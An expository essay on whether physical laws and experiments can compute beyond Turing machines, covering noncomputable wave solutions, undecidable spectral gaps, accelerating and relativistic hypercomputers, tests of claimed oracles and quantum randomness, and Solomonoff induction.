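The theorems above don't cover most physical theories, which treat space and time as continuous. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation, which describes sound and light, can turn a computable starting state into a noncomputable one.

We can build a simple example of this kind. Let the wave start at rest, with a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a central point, and choose units in which waves travel at speed 1. The height at the centre at time t is then:

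u(0, t) = f(t) + t × f′(t)

Here f′(t) is the slope of f at distance t. The waves from all the points at distance t arrive at the centre together, and this focusing makes the height of the wave there depend on the slope of f.

Now build f out of ripples near r = 1. If the nth pair of program and input halts after s steps, add the ripple

g(2^s × (r − 1)) / 2^(n+s)

where g(y) = y(1 − y²)² for y between −1 and 1, and g(y) = 0 elsewhere. If the nth pair never halts, add nothing. Each ripple is less than 1/2^(n+s) high, but its slope at r = 1 is 1/2^n.

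The function f is computable, because a program can find f(r) to within 1/2^k by running the first k pairs for k steps each and adding up the ripples for those that halt. The ripples it leaves out together contribute less than 1/2^k. But f(1) = 0, and f′(1) is the sum of 1/2^n over all n for which the nth pair halts. That sum is χ, the number whose binary digits encode the halting function. The height at the centre at time 1 is therefore χ, which no program computes.

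Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied to Pour-El and Richards in 2002 that such results depend on how we measure the closeness of two states, because computing a wave means producing closer and closer approximations to it. In the example, f is computable if waves count as close whenever their heights are close. But two starting waves can be almost equal in height everywhere and still lead to very different heights at the centre. If the first pair halts after 1,000 steps, for instance, its ripple is less than 1/2^1001 high, yet it raises the centre by 1/2 at time 1.

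We could also require two waves to have similar slopes to count as close. Then a wave is computable only if its slopes are computable, so f isn't computable, because its slope at r = 1 is χ, which isn't computable. Weihrauch and Zhong proved that if the starting state is computable in this stricter sense, the later heights are computable.

They also proved that computable waves stay computable if we measure closeness by certain averages over space, such as the energy of the difference between two waves. Very narrow ripples carry little energy, so f is computable in this sense, and so is the wave it turns into. A program can then calculate the average height at time 1 in any ball around the centre, however small, but not the height at the central point. Real instruments have some size, so they would measure an average of this kind.

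In an unpublished 1993 manuscript, which Copeland and Shagrir quote, Gandy argued that systems like this can't serve as computers. He claimed that nobody can design an analogue machine that correctly answers every halting question up to some limit, unless they already know a bound on how long the halting programs run. Our wave fits his claim. If later ripples are too narrow to make, someone may only be able to make ripples for programs that halt within S steps. They could get the same answers by running the programs for S steps. Gandy presented his claim as a challenge to anyone who proposes such a machine, and Copeland and Shagrir think the general question is open.

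### Questions about infinite times and sizes

A Turing machine is a small world with a computable law, so a program can calculate its state after any number of steps. But no program can determine for every machine whether it ever halts, which depends on the machine's whole future. If Turing machines with infinite tapes count as physical systems, the bold thesis is therefore true of them, but the super-bold thesis is false.

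The same is true of any theory in which physical systems can imitate Turing machines. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed how to compute with ideal billiard balls, which collide without losing energy. A ball on a path represents 1, and an empty path represents 0. Where two paths cross, balls that arrive at the same moment collide and leave along new paths, while a ball that arrives alone goes straight on. There are balls on the new paths exactly when both inputs are 1, so the crossing computes the logical operation "and". With mirrors to steer the balls and unlimited space, any computation can be carried out this way, so no program can decide, for every arrangement of balls and mirrors, whether a ball will ever reach a given place.

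*Universality in Computable Dynamical Systems* (González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025) describes a theorem about ideal fluids, which have no viscosity and can't be compressed. Robert Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas proved that for any reversible Turing machine, some steady flow of such a fluid carries out the machine's steps. In a steady flow, the fluid moves but its velocity at each point never changes.

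The construction turns a tape of 0s and 1s into a point in a square. The symbols from the head rightwards give the digits of x in base 3, with a 2 for each 1 on the tape, and the symbols to the left of the head give the digits of y in the same way. When the head moves one square to the right, past a symbol with digit d, the point (x, y) moves to:

(3x − d, (y + d)/3)

This stretches part of the square to three times its width and squeezes it to a third of its height, so its area stays the same, as it must because the flow can't compress the fluid. The digits also encode the machine's internal state. The mathematicians then found a flow that passes through the same disc repeatedly and on each circuit moves every particle as one step of the machine would. Whether a particle that starts at a given point ever enters a certain region then depends on whether a program halts.

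They had to choose the geometry of the space that the fluid fills to suit the machine. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas later built such flows in ordinary flat space, but with infinite energy. The flows are also as vulnerable to noise as neural networks with exact weights. If the square were a metre wide, the 40th symbol to the right of the head would change x by at most 2/3^40 metres, about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

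The spectral gap of a quantum system is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy level to the next. In a square grid of particles that all interact with their neighbours by the same rule, the gap may stay above some fixed amount or shrink towards zero as the grid grows without limit. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can decide, for every such rule, which of these happens. They designed rules that encode the run of a Turing machine in the grid's low-energy states, so that the gap depends on whether the machine halts.

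A program can compute the gap of any finite grid from a finite matrix, although a 10 × 10 grid of qubits already needs a matrix with 2^100 rows. But no program can compute, for every rule, how large a grid must be before its gap shows what happens in the limit. If one could, we could find out what happens in the limit by computing the gap for a grid of that size. So the gap might seem to vanish in every grid small enough to simulate, and then reappear in a much larger one.

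### Predictions that no program can calculate

Robert Geroch and James Hartle asked in 1986 whether a theory could predict noncomputable values for measurable quantities. They called a number measurable if a technician with finitely many instructions and plenty of raw materials could determine it to any requested accuracy.

Their main example was an approach to quantum gravity in which a prediction is a sum over all possible shapes of four-dimensional spacetime. Shapes count as the same if we can stretch one into the other without tearing. Andrei Markov proved in 1958 that no program can decide, for every pair of four-dimensional shapes, whether they are the same. If two descriptions give the same shape, a search will eventually find a way to match them, but otherwise it may go on forever. A program that tries to include each shape once therefore can't always tell whether it has already included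 a shape under another description.

This obstacle doesn't prove that the sum is noncomputable, since there might be a way to calculate it without listing the shapes. If the sum is noncomputable and a technician could measure it, then even the modest version of the physical thesis would be false in a world that obeys the theory, because the measuring procedure would compute the digits of a noncomputable number.

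Geroch and Hartle thought that physicists could still test such a theory. To check an experiment accurate to 1%, physicists need the prediction only to about 1%, and they might be clever enough to sort out the shapes that matter at that accuracy. More shapes would matter in a more accurate experiment, and sorting those out might take new ideas, as Turing expected for the later digits of his noncomputable sequence.

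### Does undecidability rule out an algorithmic universe?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue for the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm could generate our universe, and that it therefore can't be a computer simulation.

They treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a formal system whose axioms a program can list. The system must be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem it can't prove some truths. They claim that these truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of some black holes. To capture the missing truths, they add a "truth predicate" governed by axioms that no program can list. They argue that a simulation could reproduce only the part of reality that follows from the original axioms.

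Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what we can prove about a process with whether an algorithm can run it. In Conway's Game of Life, no program can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. But a computer can still run any of these patterns, because it only has to compute the next state at each step.

Applying the original argument to the Game of Life sharpens Redden's objection. If the formal system made up of the game's rules and the axioms of Peano arithmetic is consistent, there are truths about patterns that it can't prove. By the reasoning of Faizal and colleagues, no computer could then run the Game of Life, but computers run it all the time. The unprovable truths are about what happens over infinitely many steps, for instance that a certain pattern never settles down. For any finite pattern, the system can prove exactly which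 cells are on after any finite number of steps, because a record of the steps is a proof.

Faizal and colleagues would therefore have to show that some fact about a particular state at a particular time is unprovable. For black holes they rely on Chaitin's theorem that a theory can't prove, of any particular string longer than some limit, that no program shorter than the string prints it. A program can still print the string, and a theory can still prove other facts about it. Faizal and colleagues misstate the theorem as the claim that a theory can't settle any sentence whose shortest description is longer than some limit. The sentence "r = r", where r is a patternless number with a million digits, is a counterexample, because it takes about a million digits to describe but is trivial to prove.

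Faizal and colleagues require every sentence that T certifies to hold in all models of the original theory. That theory is written in first-order logic, so by Gödel's completeness theorem it already proves every sentence that holds in all its models. T therefore can't certify any of the unprovable truths they introduced it for. They could instead let T certify whatever is true in the intended model, but T would then be a description of truth, like Tarski's function V, and describing such a function is not evidence that nature computes it.

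Finally, they cite undecidable problems in physics, such as the spectral gap and whether a system of many particles reaches thermal equilibrium, as evidence that T operates in nature. But these problems arise in models with computable laws, and show that we can ask noncomputable questions about such models.

Redden's own appeal to the Church-Turing thesis is weak. He writes that nobody has shown hypercomputers to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The original thesis is only about what a human clerk can compute by following rules, and the physical thesis can't be evidence here because it is the claim in dispute. His objection defeats this argument against a computable universe, but the universe might still be noncomputable for some other reason.

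### From models to the world

Gandy's theorem applies to our world only if its assumptions are true here. It is still useful because the assumptions are easier to test than the physical thesis. Arrighi and Dowek point out that the thesis has a complicated logical form: for every physical system, there is a computable function that gives the right result for every starting state. No finite set of observations can refute this, because some computable function fits any finite set of results. But if we assume a specific maximum speed for signals, a single faster signal would refute the assumption.

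The counterexamples show that a theory's equations alone don't guarantee computability. It doesn't follow that anything in nature carries out Nielsen's operation, or that anyone could prepare the halting wave. Nielsen called for physical principles that would justify excluding such operations, and Arrighi and Dowek's theorem is one attempt to supply them.

The spectral gap theorem is about infinite grids, whereas a real crystal has finitely many atoms. Once we fix how the atoms interact, the gap of a finite model of the crystal is computable, though perhaps far too hard to calculate in practice. But physicists often approximate large crystals by infinite grids, and they try to learn about the infinite grids by studying small finite ones. The theorem shows that no method of doing this gives the right answer for every interaction.

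## Machines beyond Turing's limit and what observation could show

Unlike the worlds that violate Gandy's assumptions, two better-known designs for hypercomputation don't need H to be built in from the start. They run an ordinary program and fit infinitely many of its steps into a time an observer can wait.

### A machine that doubles its speed

Hermann Weyl raised the possibility of a device that performs infinitely many steps in a finite time in 1927, according to Potgieter (2006), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*. Suppose a Turing machine takes 1/2 second for its first step, 1/4 second for its second, 1/8 second for its third, and so on. After n steps, 1 − 1/2^n seconds have passed, so the machine gets through all its steps within one second. To find H(m, n), we could give it these instructions:

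1. Write 0 on a reserved square.
2. Run program m on input n without touching the reserved square.
3. If m halts, write 1 on the reserved square and stop.

After one second we look at the reserved square. It shows 1 if m halted, however late, and 0 if m ran forever.

This doesn't contradict the proof that no program computes H. Ord (2002) points out in *Hypercomputation* that if m runs forever, the machine can't find this out and then halt. The program Q in that proof has to halt when it learns that a program runs forever, but an accelerating machine has the answer only after the last second has passed and no steps remain. The proof does have a counterpart for accelerating machines. Potgieter notes that no accelerating machine solves the halting problem for accelerating machines.

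It is also unclear what the square shows after infinitely many steps. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times in a finite period. He argued that it could be neither on nor off afterwards, because each "on" was followed by an "off" and each "off" by an "on". Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that Thomson's description covers only that period, so it implies nothing about the lamp's state afterwards.

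In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Müller (2011) turns this reply into a dilemma. If the earlier steps don't determine the final state of the reserved square either, the machine has no output. So we need a rule connecting that final state to the earlier steps, such as that the square changes only when the machine changes it. But suppose an accelerating machine writes the digits of π on a single square, each replacing the one before. Under this rule, the square should end up holding the last digit written, but π has no last digit.

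We can avoid the contradiction by assuming only that a square keeps its symbol if it stops changing at some point. This weaker rule applies to the reserved square, which changes at most once after the start, but not to the square with the digits of π, which never stops changing. Müller considers similar repairs and finds them ad hoc, partly because the machine itself also goes through infinitely many changes. But the weaker rule is consistent, and it requires only that the square outlast the machine. Under this rule, an accelerating machine could answer any limit-computable yes-or-no question by displaying its current guess on the square.

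The physical objections are more serious. If the squares are a millimetre wide, the head must move faster than light by the 39th step. Shrinking the parts at each step would avoid this for a while, but *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) notes that very small parts run into quantum limits and the machine would need an exponentially growing range of energies. The 144th step would also have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, and physicists don't expect current theories to hold at such short times.

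The machine also needs infinite space to compute a noncomputable function. *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?* (2009) cites a proof that an accelerating machine computes only a computable function if it uses finitely many squares on each input. With finitely many squares, the machine has finitely many configurations, so it must either halt or repeat one. An ordinary program can simulate it until then and work out what the reserved square will contain.

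### A computer on an endless path

In general relativity, two clocks that take different paths between the same two events can record different amounts of time. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, takes this to an extreme. It contains an endless path on which a clock would record infinite time, and an event that signals from every point of that path can reach. An observer can get to this event after a finite time on her own clock. She could use the path to find H(m, n) as follows:

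1. Set a computer to run program m on input n, and to send a signal if m halts.
2. Send the computer along the endless path.
3. Travel to the event.
4. Conclude that m halts if a signal has arrived, and that m runs forever if none has.

By its own clock, this computer always runs at its normal speed.

*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes a simple example of Hogarth's. He removes one point from ordinary flat spacetime and stretches all distances and times near the gap, more strongly the closer they are to it. A path that would have reached the missing point after an hour can then take forever. Light can still travel between the same events as before, because the stretching is equal in all directions. An observer who passes the gap at a safe distance can therefore receive signals from the whole path.

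According to *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008), Hogarth used such computers as parts of further computers and showed that each round of nesting would answer harder questions, one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. With no limit on the number of rounds, the computers would decide every sentence of arithmetic.

Nobody thinks that our universe has a point missing, but some standard solutions of Einstein's equations are also Malament–Hogarth spacetimes. One is anti-de Sitter space, which physicists widely use as a theoretical model. It has a negative cosmological constant, whereas the accelerating expansion of our universe suggests a positive one. Another is the ideal rotating black hole, which has an inner horizon as well as an outer one. If the computer stays outside and the observer falls in, she could receive signals from the computer's entire infinite future by the time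 she reaches the inner horizon.

In all these spacetimes, prediction is impossible in some places. A spacetime is globally hyperbolic if we can slice it into successive moments so that complete information about one moment determines everything else. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains why no Malament–Hogarth spacetime has this property. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) shows that the observer reads the answer on or beyond the boundary of what earlier conditions determine. Beyond that boundary, something that no earlier condition determined might reach her and look like the computer's signal.

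Roger Penrose conjectured that realistic spacetimes don't have such boundaries, or that any disturbance destroys them. In a rotating black hole, for example, light that falls in over the infinite future outside piles up at the inner horizon. The observer receives it in a shorter and shorter time, so its frequency and energy grow without limit.

### Quantum limits on the speed-up

Borsten and Kim calculate how much time an observer could gain, taking quantum effects into account. They define the time advantage α as the computer's elapsed time divided by the observer's.

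Even in flat spacetime, an observer can gain time by accelerating while the computer coasts, because the accelerating traveller ages less. But quantum field theory predicts that empty space feels warm to an accelerating observer, and warmer the more she accelerates. This is the Unruh effect. If she can survive temperatures up to T, then over a time τ on her own clock:

ln α ≤ πTτ

The units here set the speed of light, Boltzmann's constant and the reduced Planck constant to 1. An observer who can survive 300 kelvin could gain a speed-up of at most about 10^(5 × 10^13) in one second. To get near that limit, she would have to accelerate at more than 10^21 times Earth's gravity, which would crush her. The bound is far too large to matter to engineers, but because it is finite, the speed-up can only let her see more steps of a program and can't show her that the program runs forever.

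In anti-de Sitter space, classical physics allows an infinite time advantage. The computer accelerates outwards forever and feels a constant temperature T, which may be low. But at any temperature above zero, a particle energetic enough to destroy the computer will almost certainly hit it eventually. If the computer can survive collisions up to energy E, it lasts for a time of order e^(E/T). Borsten and Kim find that this finite lifetime again limits ln α to about E times the observer's waiting time.

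The black hole has to last forever as well, but black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation. Several conjectures about quantum gravity imply that no charge or other property of a black hole can stop this permanently. Someone could keep the hole from evaporating by surrounding it with heat at the same temperature, but the heat would eventually destroy the computer. The observer's time advantage would then be finite, though Borsten and Kim find no upper limit on it for a single fall. To use the method again, she would have to cross the inner horizon, and they cite a proposed principle of quantum gravity that implies she would burn up there.

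If the computer has a finite lifetime, the absence of a signal is also ambiguous, because the observer gets no signal whether the program runs forever or the computer burns up before the program halts.

Memory is limited too. By Bekenstein's bound, a computer of diameter D and energy E has at most e^(πED) possible memory states in the same units. A deterministic computer with N possible states halts or starts repeating itself within N steps. Even with infinite time, it could therefore answer only the halting questions that fit in its memory, and an ordinary computer could in principle answer those too.

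Borsten and Kim rely on rough estimates and on conjectures about quantum gravity, so they haven't proved that hypercomputation is impossible. They also leave out some exotic cases, such as an observer made of pure information and travelling as light. But their analysis removes the main reason to take these schemes seriously, which was that a well-tested theory seemed to permit them.

### Could anyone recognise a hypercomputer?

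In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Martin Davis imagines engineers who guarantee that their machine's endless output is a noncomputable sequence of numbers. However long we watch, we will see only finitely many of them, and any finite list of numbers is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many noncomputable ones.

Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, likes this argument but worries that it proves too much. We have checked only finitely many of a calculator's products, and they also fit functions that differ from multiplication on larger numbers. Evidence for any universal law is limited in the same way. Every planetary orbit observed so far is compatible with gravity changing next year. If we can still reasonably believe in gravity or in calculators, finite evidence alone doesn't make belief in a hypercomputer unreasonable.

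Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, point out, however, that we know how digital computers work inside, so we can in principle prove what a program will do on every input. They treat a hypercomputer as a black box and assume we know only its inputs and outputs. But a proof about a program applies to a real computer only if the computer's parts obey the laws we think they do. If we had equally good evidence for a theory that allowed hypercomputation, and could inspect the machine, we would have similar grounds for trusting a hypercomputer. No such theory is available, so the hypercomputer's answers would have to provide most of the evidence.

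Chow imagines asking a supposed halting machine whether a search for a contradiction in some very strong axioms of set theory would ever halt. If the machine answers "no", he asks, should we become more confident in the axioms, in the physical theory behind the machine, or in neither? A "no" could reasonably raise our confidence in either the axioms or the theory, depending on which we trusted more beforehand. But it would be weak evidence that the machine works, because a box that always answered "no" would give the same answer.

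### Which answers can we check?

We can check a box's answers about halting by running the programs, but this works better for some answers than for others:

| The box's answer | If the program halts | If the program runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Running it eventually confirms the answer | Running it never refutes the answer |
| "Never halts" | Running it eventually refutes the answer | Running it never confirms the answer |

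We can prove that some programs run forever, but not all of those that do. Confirming a correct "halts" answer can also take impossibly long. Leitsch and colleagues prove that no computable limit exists on the length of the shortest proof of such an answer. If one did, we could compute H by searching all proofs up to that length.

Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing a box on problems whose answers people already know. For example, the proof of BB(5) settles which five-state machines halt on a blank tape, so one wrong answer about such a machine would show that the box does not compute H. Right answers would prove much less, since the box might contain the deciders from that proof. They would find it more impressive if the box took no longer on problems with very long proofs than on other problems, though this would still not verify that it computes H.

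For some problems, we can test a box that is far more powerful than we are. Leitsch and colleagues give the example of a box that reports that two networks are different even after any relabelling of their points. We secretly pick one, shuffle its labels, and have the box identify which one we picked. If the networks are the same apart from their labels, the box can do no better than chance, so the probability that it is right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Similar tests exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But all those problems are computable, so passing the tests wouldn't show that the box is a hypercomputer.

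### When a claimed oracle is falsifiable

Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, that is, some possible observation would refute it. Jessica Taylor asked whether the claim that a box is an oracle can meet this standard. If the box answers only "halts" or "never halts", the claim that it is an oracle for H isn't falsifiable, because observation might never expose a false "halts".

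Taylor therefore considers a more demanding oracle, whose answer is either "never halts" or a number of steps within which the program will halt. Running the program will expose any wrong answer. If the answer is "never halts", it is refuted when the program halts. If the answer is a million steps, we run the program for a million steps and check whether it has halted. No program can answer correctly in every case, because such a program would compute H.

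The same idea works for higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Suppose we ask whether program m halts on every input. If the box outputs "yes", it must also output, for any input we choose, a number of steps within which m will halt. If it outputs "no", it must also output an input on which m runs forever. If either answer is wrong, running m on some input for finitely many steps will show the error.

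Vanessa Kosoy objected that this assumes an observer can receive a number of any size all at once. Real observers get only finitely many bits at a time, so the box would have to send a long number digit by digit. A false oracle could then say that a program halts and send digits forever when we ask for the number of steps. For example, it could answer according to a nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic in which a search for a contradiction in those axioms halts after a number of steps larger than every ordinary number. No finite part of the number it sends would show that its answer was false.

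We can't fix this by setting a computable limit on the number of digits. If a true oracle's answers always fit within such a limit, we could compute H without the oracle by running each program for the largest number of steps that can be written in that many digits.

Kosoy also pointed to a general theorem. Suppose a box answers numbered questions with 0 or 1, and a hypothesis specifies every answer. If a program can refute every other sequence of answers after finitely many bits, and never refutes the specified sequence, then that sequence is computable. To find its first n bits, we run the program on longer and longer strings until it has refuted every continuation of all but one of the 2^n possible beginnings. This must happen eventually, because a wrong beginning with unrefuted continuations of every length would also have an infinite continuation that the program never refutes. Since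 H is not computable, no program can test, in this sense, the hypothesis that a box gives all the values of H.

Her theorem still allows tests of hypotheses that leave some answers open. In the second part of her account, Taylor found such a hypothesis that implies hypercomputation. It concerns an arbitration oracle, which takes programs that output 0 or 1 if they halt. The oracle must reply with the program's output if the program halts, and may reply with either bit if it runs forever. A reply can be wrong only if the program halts, so running the program eventually reveals any error.

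No program can be an arbitration oracle. If one were, we could write a program N that queries it about N itself and outputs the opposite bit. N would halt, so the oracle's reply would have to equal N's output, which contradicts how N was built. The claim that a box is an arbitration oracle can therefore be falsified using only single bits.

An oracle for H can serve as an arbitration oracle, but some arbitration oracles are too weak to compute H. Taylor argues that falsification can't take us beyond arbitration oracles if we reason from the Peano axioms. With an arbitration oracle, one can go through the sentences about a supposedly stronger oracle and declare each true or false, without ever contradicting the axioms or the earlier declarations. A box that uses only an arbitration oracle could therefore pass for an oracle for H, and no proof from those axioms could show otherwise. Someone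 might still prefer the hypothesis that the box is an oracle for H because it is simpler, but that judgment of probability wouldn't refute the alternative.

Davis's objection still applies to confirmation. An ordinary computer with a stored table could produce any finite list of an arbitration oracle's replies, so we could never establish from the replies alone that no program was producing them. But the hypothesis makes definite predictions that could prove false, as scientific laws do.

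### Tests of quantum random bits

Quantum random number generators are commercially available, and some physicists claim that their output is noncomputable. If the bits are independent and random, as quantum theory predicts, an infinite sequence of them is noncomputable with probability one. Several groups have looked for evidence of noncomputability in finite samples.

*How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (2009) compares strings from five sources. Two were the mathematics programs Mathematica and Maple, whose pseudo-random strings of 2^32 bits (about 4.3 billion) are computable and eventually repeat. The third was the binary digits of π, which are computable but never repeat. The other two were Quantis, a commercial quantum device, and a quantum experiment in Vienna. The paper reports that tests distinguished the computable sources from the quantum ones. In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum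 Randomness Incomputability*, Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010) claim that such tests provide experimental evidence of noncomputability, though they acknowledge that noncomputability is a property of infinite sequences.

One kind of test uses the bits to look for prime numbers. Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen's method checks whether an odd number n is prime by picking a random number a and finding the remainder when a^((n−1)/2) is divided by n. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, the remainder is 1 or n − 1, and a separate quick calculation shows which to expect. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, so it isn't prime. With a = 2, the remainder is 1, as expected for a prime, so this choice doesn't show that 561 isn't prime. With a = 5, the remainder is 67, which does. For any odd number that isn't prime, at least half of the possible choices of a show that it isn't.

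Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that the method makes no mistakes if it takes enough values of a from a long string that no program much shorter than the string can print. An experimenter can therefore take the values from the bits being tested and count how often they fail to show that known composite numbers are not prime. If bits from a quantum source are harder to compress than pseudo-random ones, they might fail less often.

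*Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018) compares a quantum generator with several pseudo-random ones using tests of this kind, and finds no strong advantage for the quantum bits. In *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021) tested two more quantum generators with almost 1,000 times the statistical power of an earlier search. One generator measures fluctuations in the quantum vacuum, and the other the polarisation of entangled photons. For the photon generator, they used strings made by repeating the same bits. Such strings are easy to compress, so they show whether the tests can detect repetition.

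Greater statistical power makes small differences between sources of bits easier to detect, but it can't show that a difference comes from noncomputability. For example, a detector that records slightly too many 1s produces bits that differ from those of a good software random number generator, but a computable sequence can have the same excess of 1s.

Compressibility is also a poor guide to computability. A sequence with the nth digit of χ at position 2^n and 0 everywhere else is noncomputable, but its first 2^32 bits contain at most 32 that aren't 0, so they are very easy to compress. Conversely, a program can print 2^32 stored, patternless bits and then print 0s forever. Its output is computable, but a randomness test applied only to the stored bits will find no pattern. Any finite sample could come from either a computable or a noncomputable sequence, so the case for noncomputable quantum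 bits rests mainly on quantum theory and the evidence for it.

### How precisely can we measure?

A physical constant might also be a noncomputable number. If a constant equalled χ, for instance, measuring it more precisely would reveal more values of H. But according to Tegmark, the best relative precision so far is roughly one part in 10^22, which gravitational-wave detectors achieve when they measure changes in length. That corresponds to about 73 binary digits.

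Tegmark also gives the diameter of the observable universe as about 10^62 times the Planck length, which he takes to be the smallest meaningful distance. Measuring a length that large to the nearest Planck length would give only about 206 binary digits. A short computable table can match any result of this precision.

These figures don't show that physical constants are computable. If a theory predicted that a certain constant was χ, physicists could compare its measured digits with the proved values of H. A mismatch would refute the theory, and a match would support it, since 73 digits are unlikely to agree by chance. Without such a theory, we couldn't tell from the digits whether the constant was computable.

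### Laboratory protocols

Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*, argues that reproducible experiments compute functions, and that these functions are computable. He began with a chemist's question about whether the solubility function exists, given that measured solubility depends on the solvent, the temperature, how the sample is prepared and much else.

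He answers by fixing all these details in a protocol, which specifies which samples are admissible, what to do with them, when to stop, and how to turn the record into a finite report. The protocol then defines a function that maps a description of each admissible sample to the resulting report. Different protocols may define different functions, and chemists need further evidence before they can treat those functions as measurements of the same quantity.

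Pérez Castillo assumes a restricted physical Church–Turing thesis, which directly implies that the report function is computable. Under this thesis, for every fixed, reproducible laboratory protocol, some program returns the same report as the experiment on every admissible input for which the experiment finishes. If the protocol also lets us request a result to within 1/2^n for any n, and a program can compute the settings needed, then the exact quantity is also a computable function.

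If repeated runs give different reports, the protocol instead determines a probability for each report. The assumption is then that some program with a source of random bits produces reports with the same probabilities. The coin with bias χ would violate this, since its probability of heads is noncomputable.

Pérez Castillo acknowledges that his argument is conditional, and that a reproducible experiment whose results were systematically beyond what any program could compute would refute its main assumption. The technician whom Geroch and Hartle imagined measuring a noncomputable number would be carrying out such an experiment. Pérez Castillo explains what it would mean for laboratory results to be computable, but he gives no independent evidence that they are, since he already assumes that a program can reproduce every report. If a protocol admits only finitely many samples, as any real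 one probably does, its deterministic report function is a finite table and would be computable even in a world with noncomputable laws.

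## Predicting a noncomputable world with computable hypotheses

Finite observations can't show whether a world is computable, so a way of predicting that works in either case would be useful. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed combining all computable ways of predicting into one. His method seems to assume that the world is computable, and people disagree about whether this matters.

### A mixture of all computable predictors

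Suppose we see a sequence of bits one at a time, and before each one we must say how likely it is to be 1. A predictor is a rule that gives this probability for every possible string of earlier bits. Its logarithmic loss is the sum of −log₂ q over the bits seen, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that came. A bit adds 1 to the loss if the predictor gave it probability 1/2, 2 if it gave 1/4, nothing if it gave 1, and infinity if it gave 0.

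Let μ(x) be the product of the probabilities that a predictor gave to the successive bits of a string x. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the predictor's loss on x is −log₂ μ(x).

We can combine predictors by taking a weighted average of their values of μ(x). For example, let one predictor treat the bits as fair coin flips and have weight 3/4, and let another be certain that every bit is 0 and have weight 1/4. If only 0s arrive, the mixture predicts as follows:

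| 0s seen so far | Probability that the next bit is 0 | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.678 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 1.193 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 1.541 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.996 |

After n zeros the average is 3/4 × 1/2^n + 1/4. It never falls below 1/4, so the mixture never loses more than 2 points in total.

The Solomonoff prior does the same with every computable predictor. As with Chaitin's Ω, we write programs so that none is the beginning of another. Let |p| be the length of program p in bits, and μ_p the function that belongs to p's predictions. Then:

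M(x) = the sum of μ_p(x) / 2^|p| over all programs p that compute a predictor

Given x, the prior's probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). The weights add up to at most 1, and if they add up to less, dividing them by their sum reduces the loss.

The main theorem about the prior has a very short proof. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term:

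M(x) ≥ μ_p(x) / 2^|p|

Taking logarithms gives:

loss of the prior on x ≤ loss of p on x + |p|

This proof does not depend on where x came from. Sterkenburg (2026) emphasises in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds on every sequence, including those that no program could produce.

Suppose a 100-bit program predicts 0 with probability 1 every time, and a million 0s arrive. The program loses nothing, so the prior loses at most 100 points over the million bits. The prior loses at least 1 point each time it gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most 100 times. If the program instead gives each 0 a probability of 99%, it loses about 14,500 points and the prior loses at most about 14,600. A predictor that always gives probability 1/2 loses a million points.

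The bound is less useful against programs that contain a lot of stored data. A program that stores the next million bits is about a million bits long, so the prior might do no better against it than a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each bit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a bound that accounts for this by giving the prior an oracle that represents all the information already available to it. The prior's extra loss against another predictor is then limited by how much information that predictor already contains about the data.

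Researchers often use a slightly broader mixture, which Leonid Levin made precise around 1970 and which also includes programs that may at some point stop making predictions. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines this mixture, M(x), as the probability that a universal machine's output starts with x if coin flips supply its program. A bound of the same kind holds for M. According to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), believing that a program chosen this way prints the data is equivalent to believing in a mixture over a much larger class of worlds that involve chance.

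### Worlds with chance

The prior can learn the probabilities in a world whose history is noncomputable only because of coin flips. The law of such a world is computable, so a predictor that uses this law is in the mixture. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) bounds the difference between the prior's probabilities and the true ones under any computable law. If the law has a 100-bit program, the expected squared errors add up to less than 70 over an endless sequence, so the errors shrink towards zero with probability one.

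The law itself may be noncomputable, as with the coin that lands heads with probability χ, which encodes the halting function. No program in the mixture has χ built in, but the mixture contains Laplace's rule, which, after k heads in n flips, gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip.

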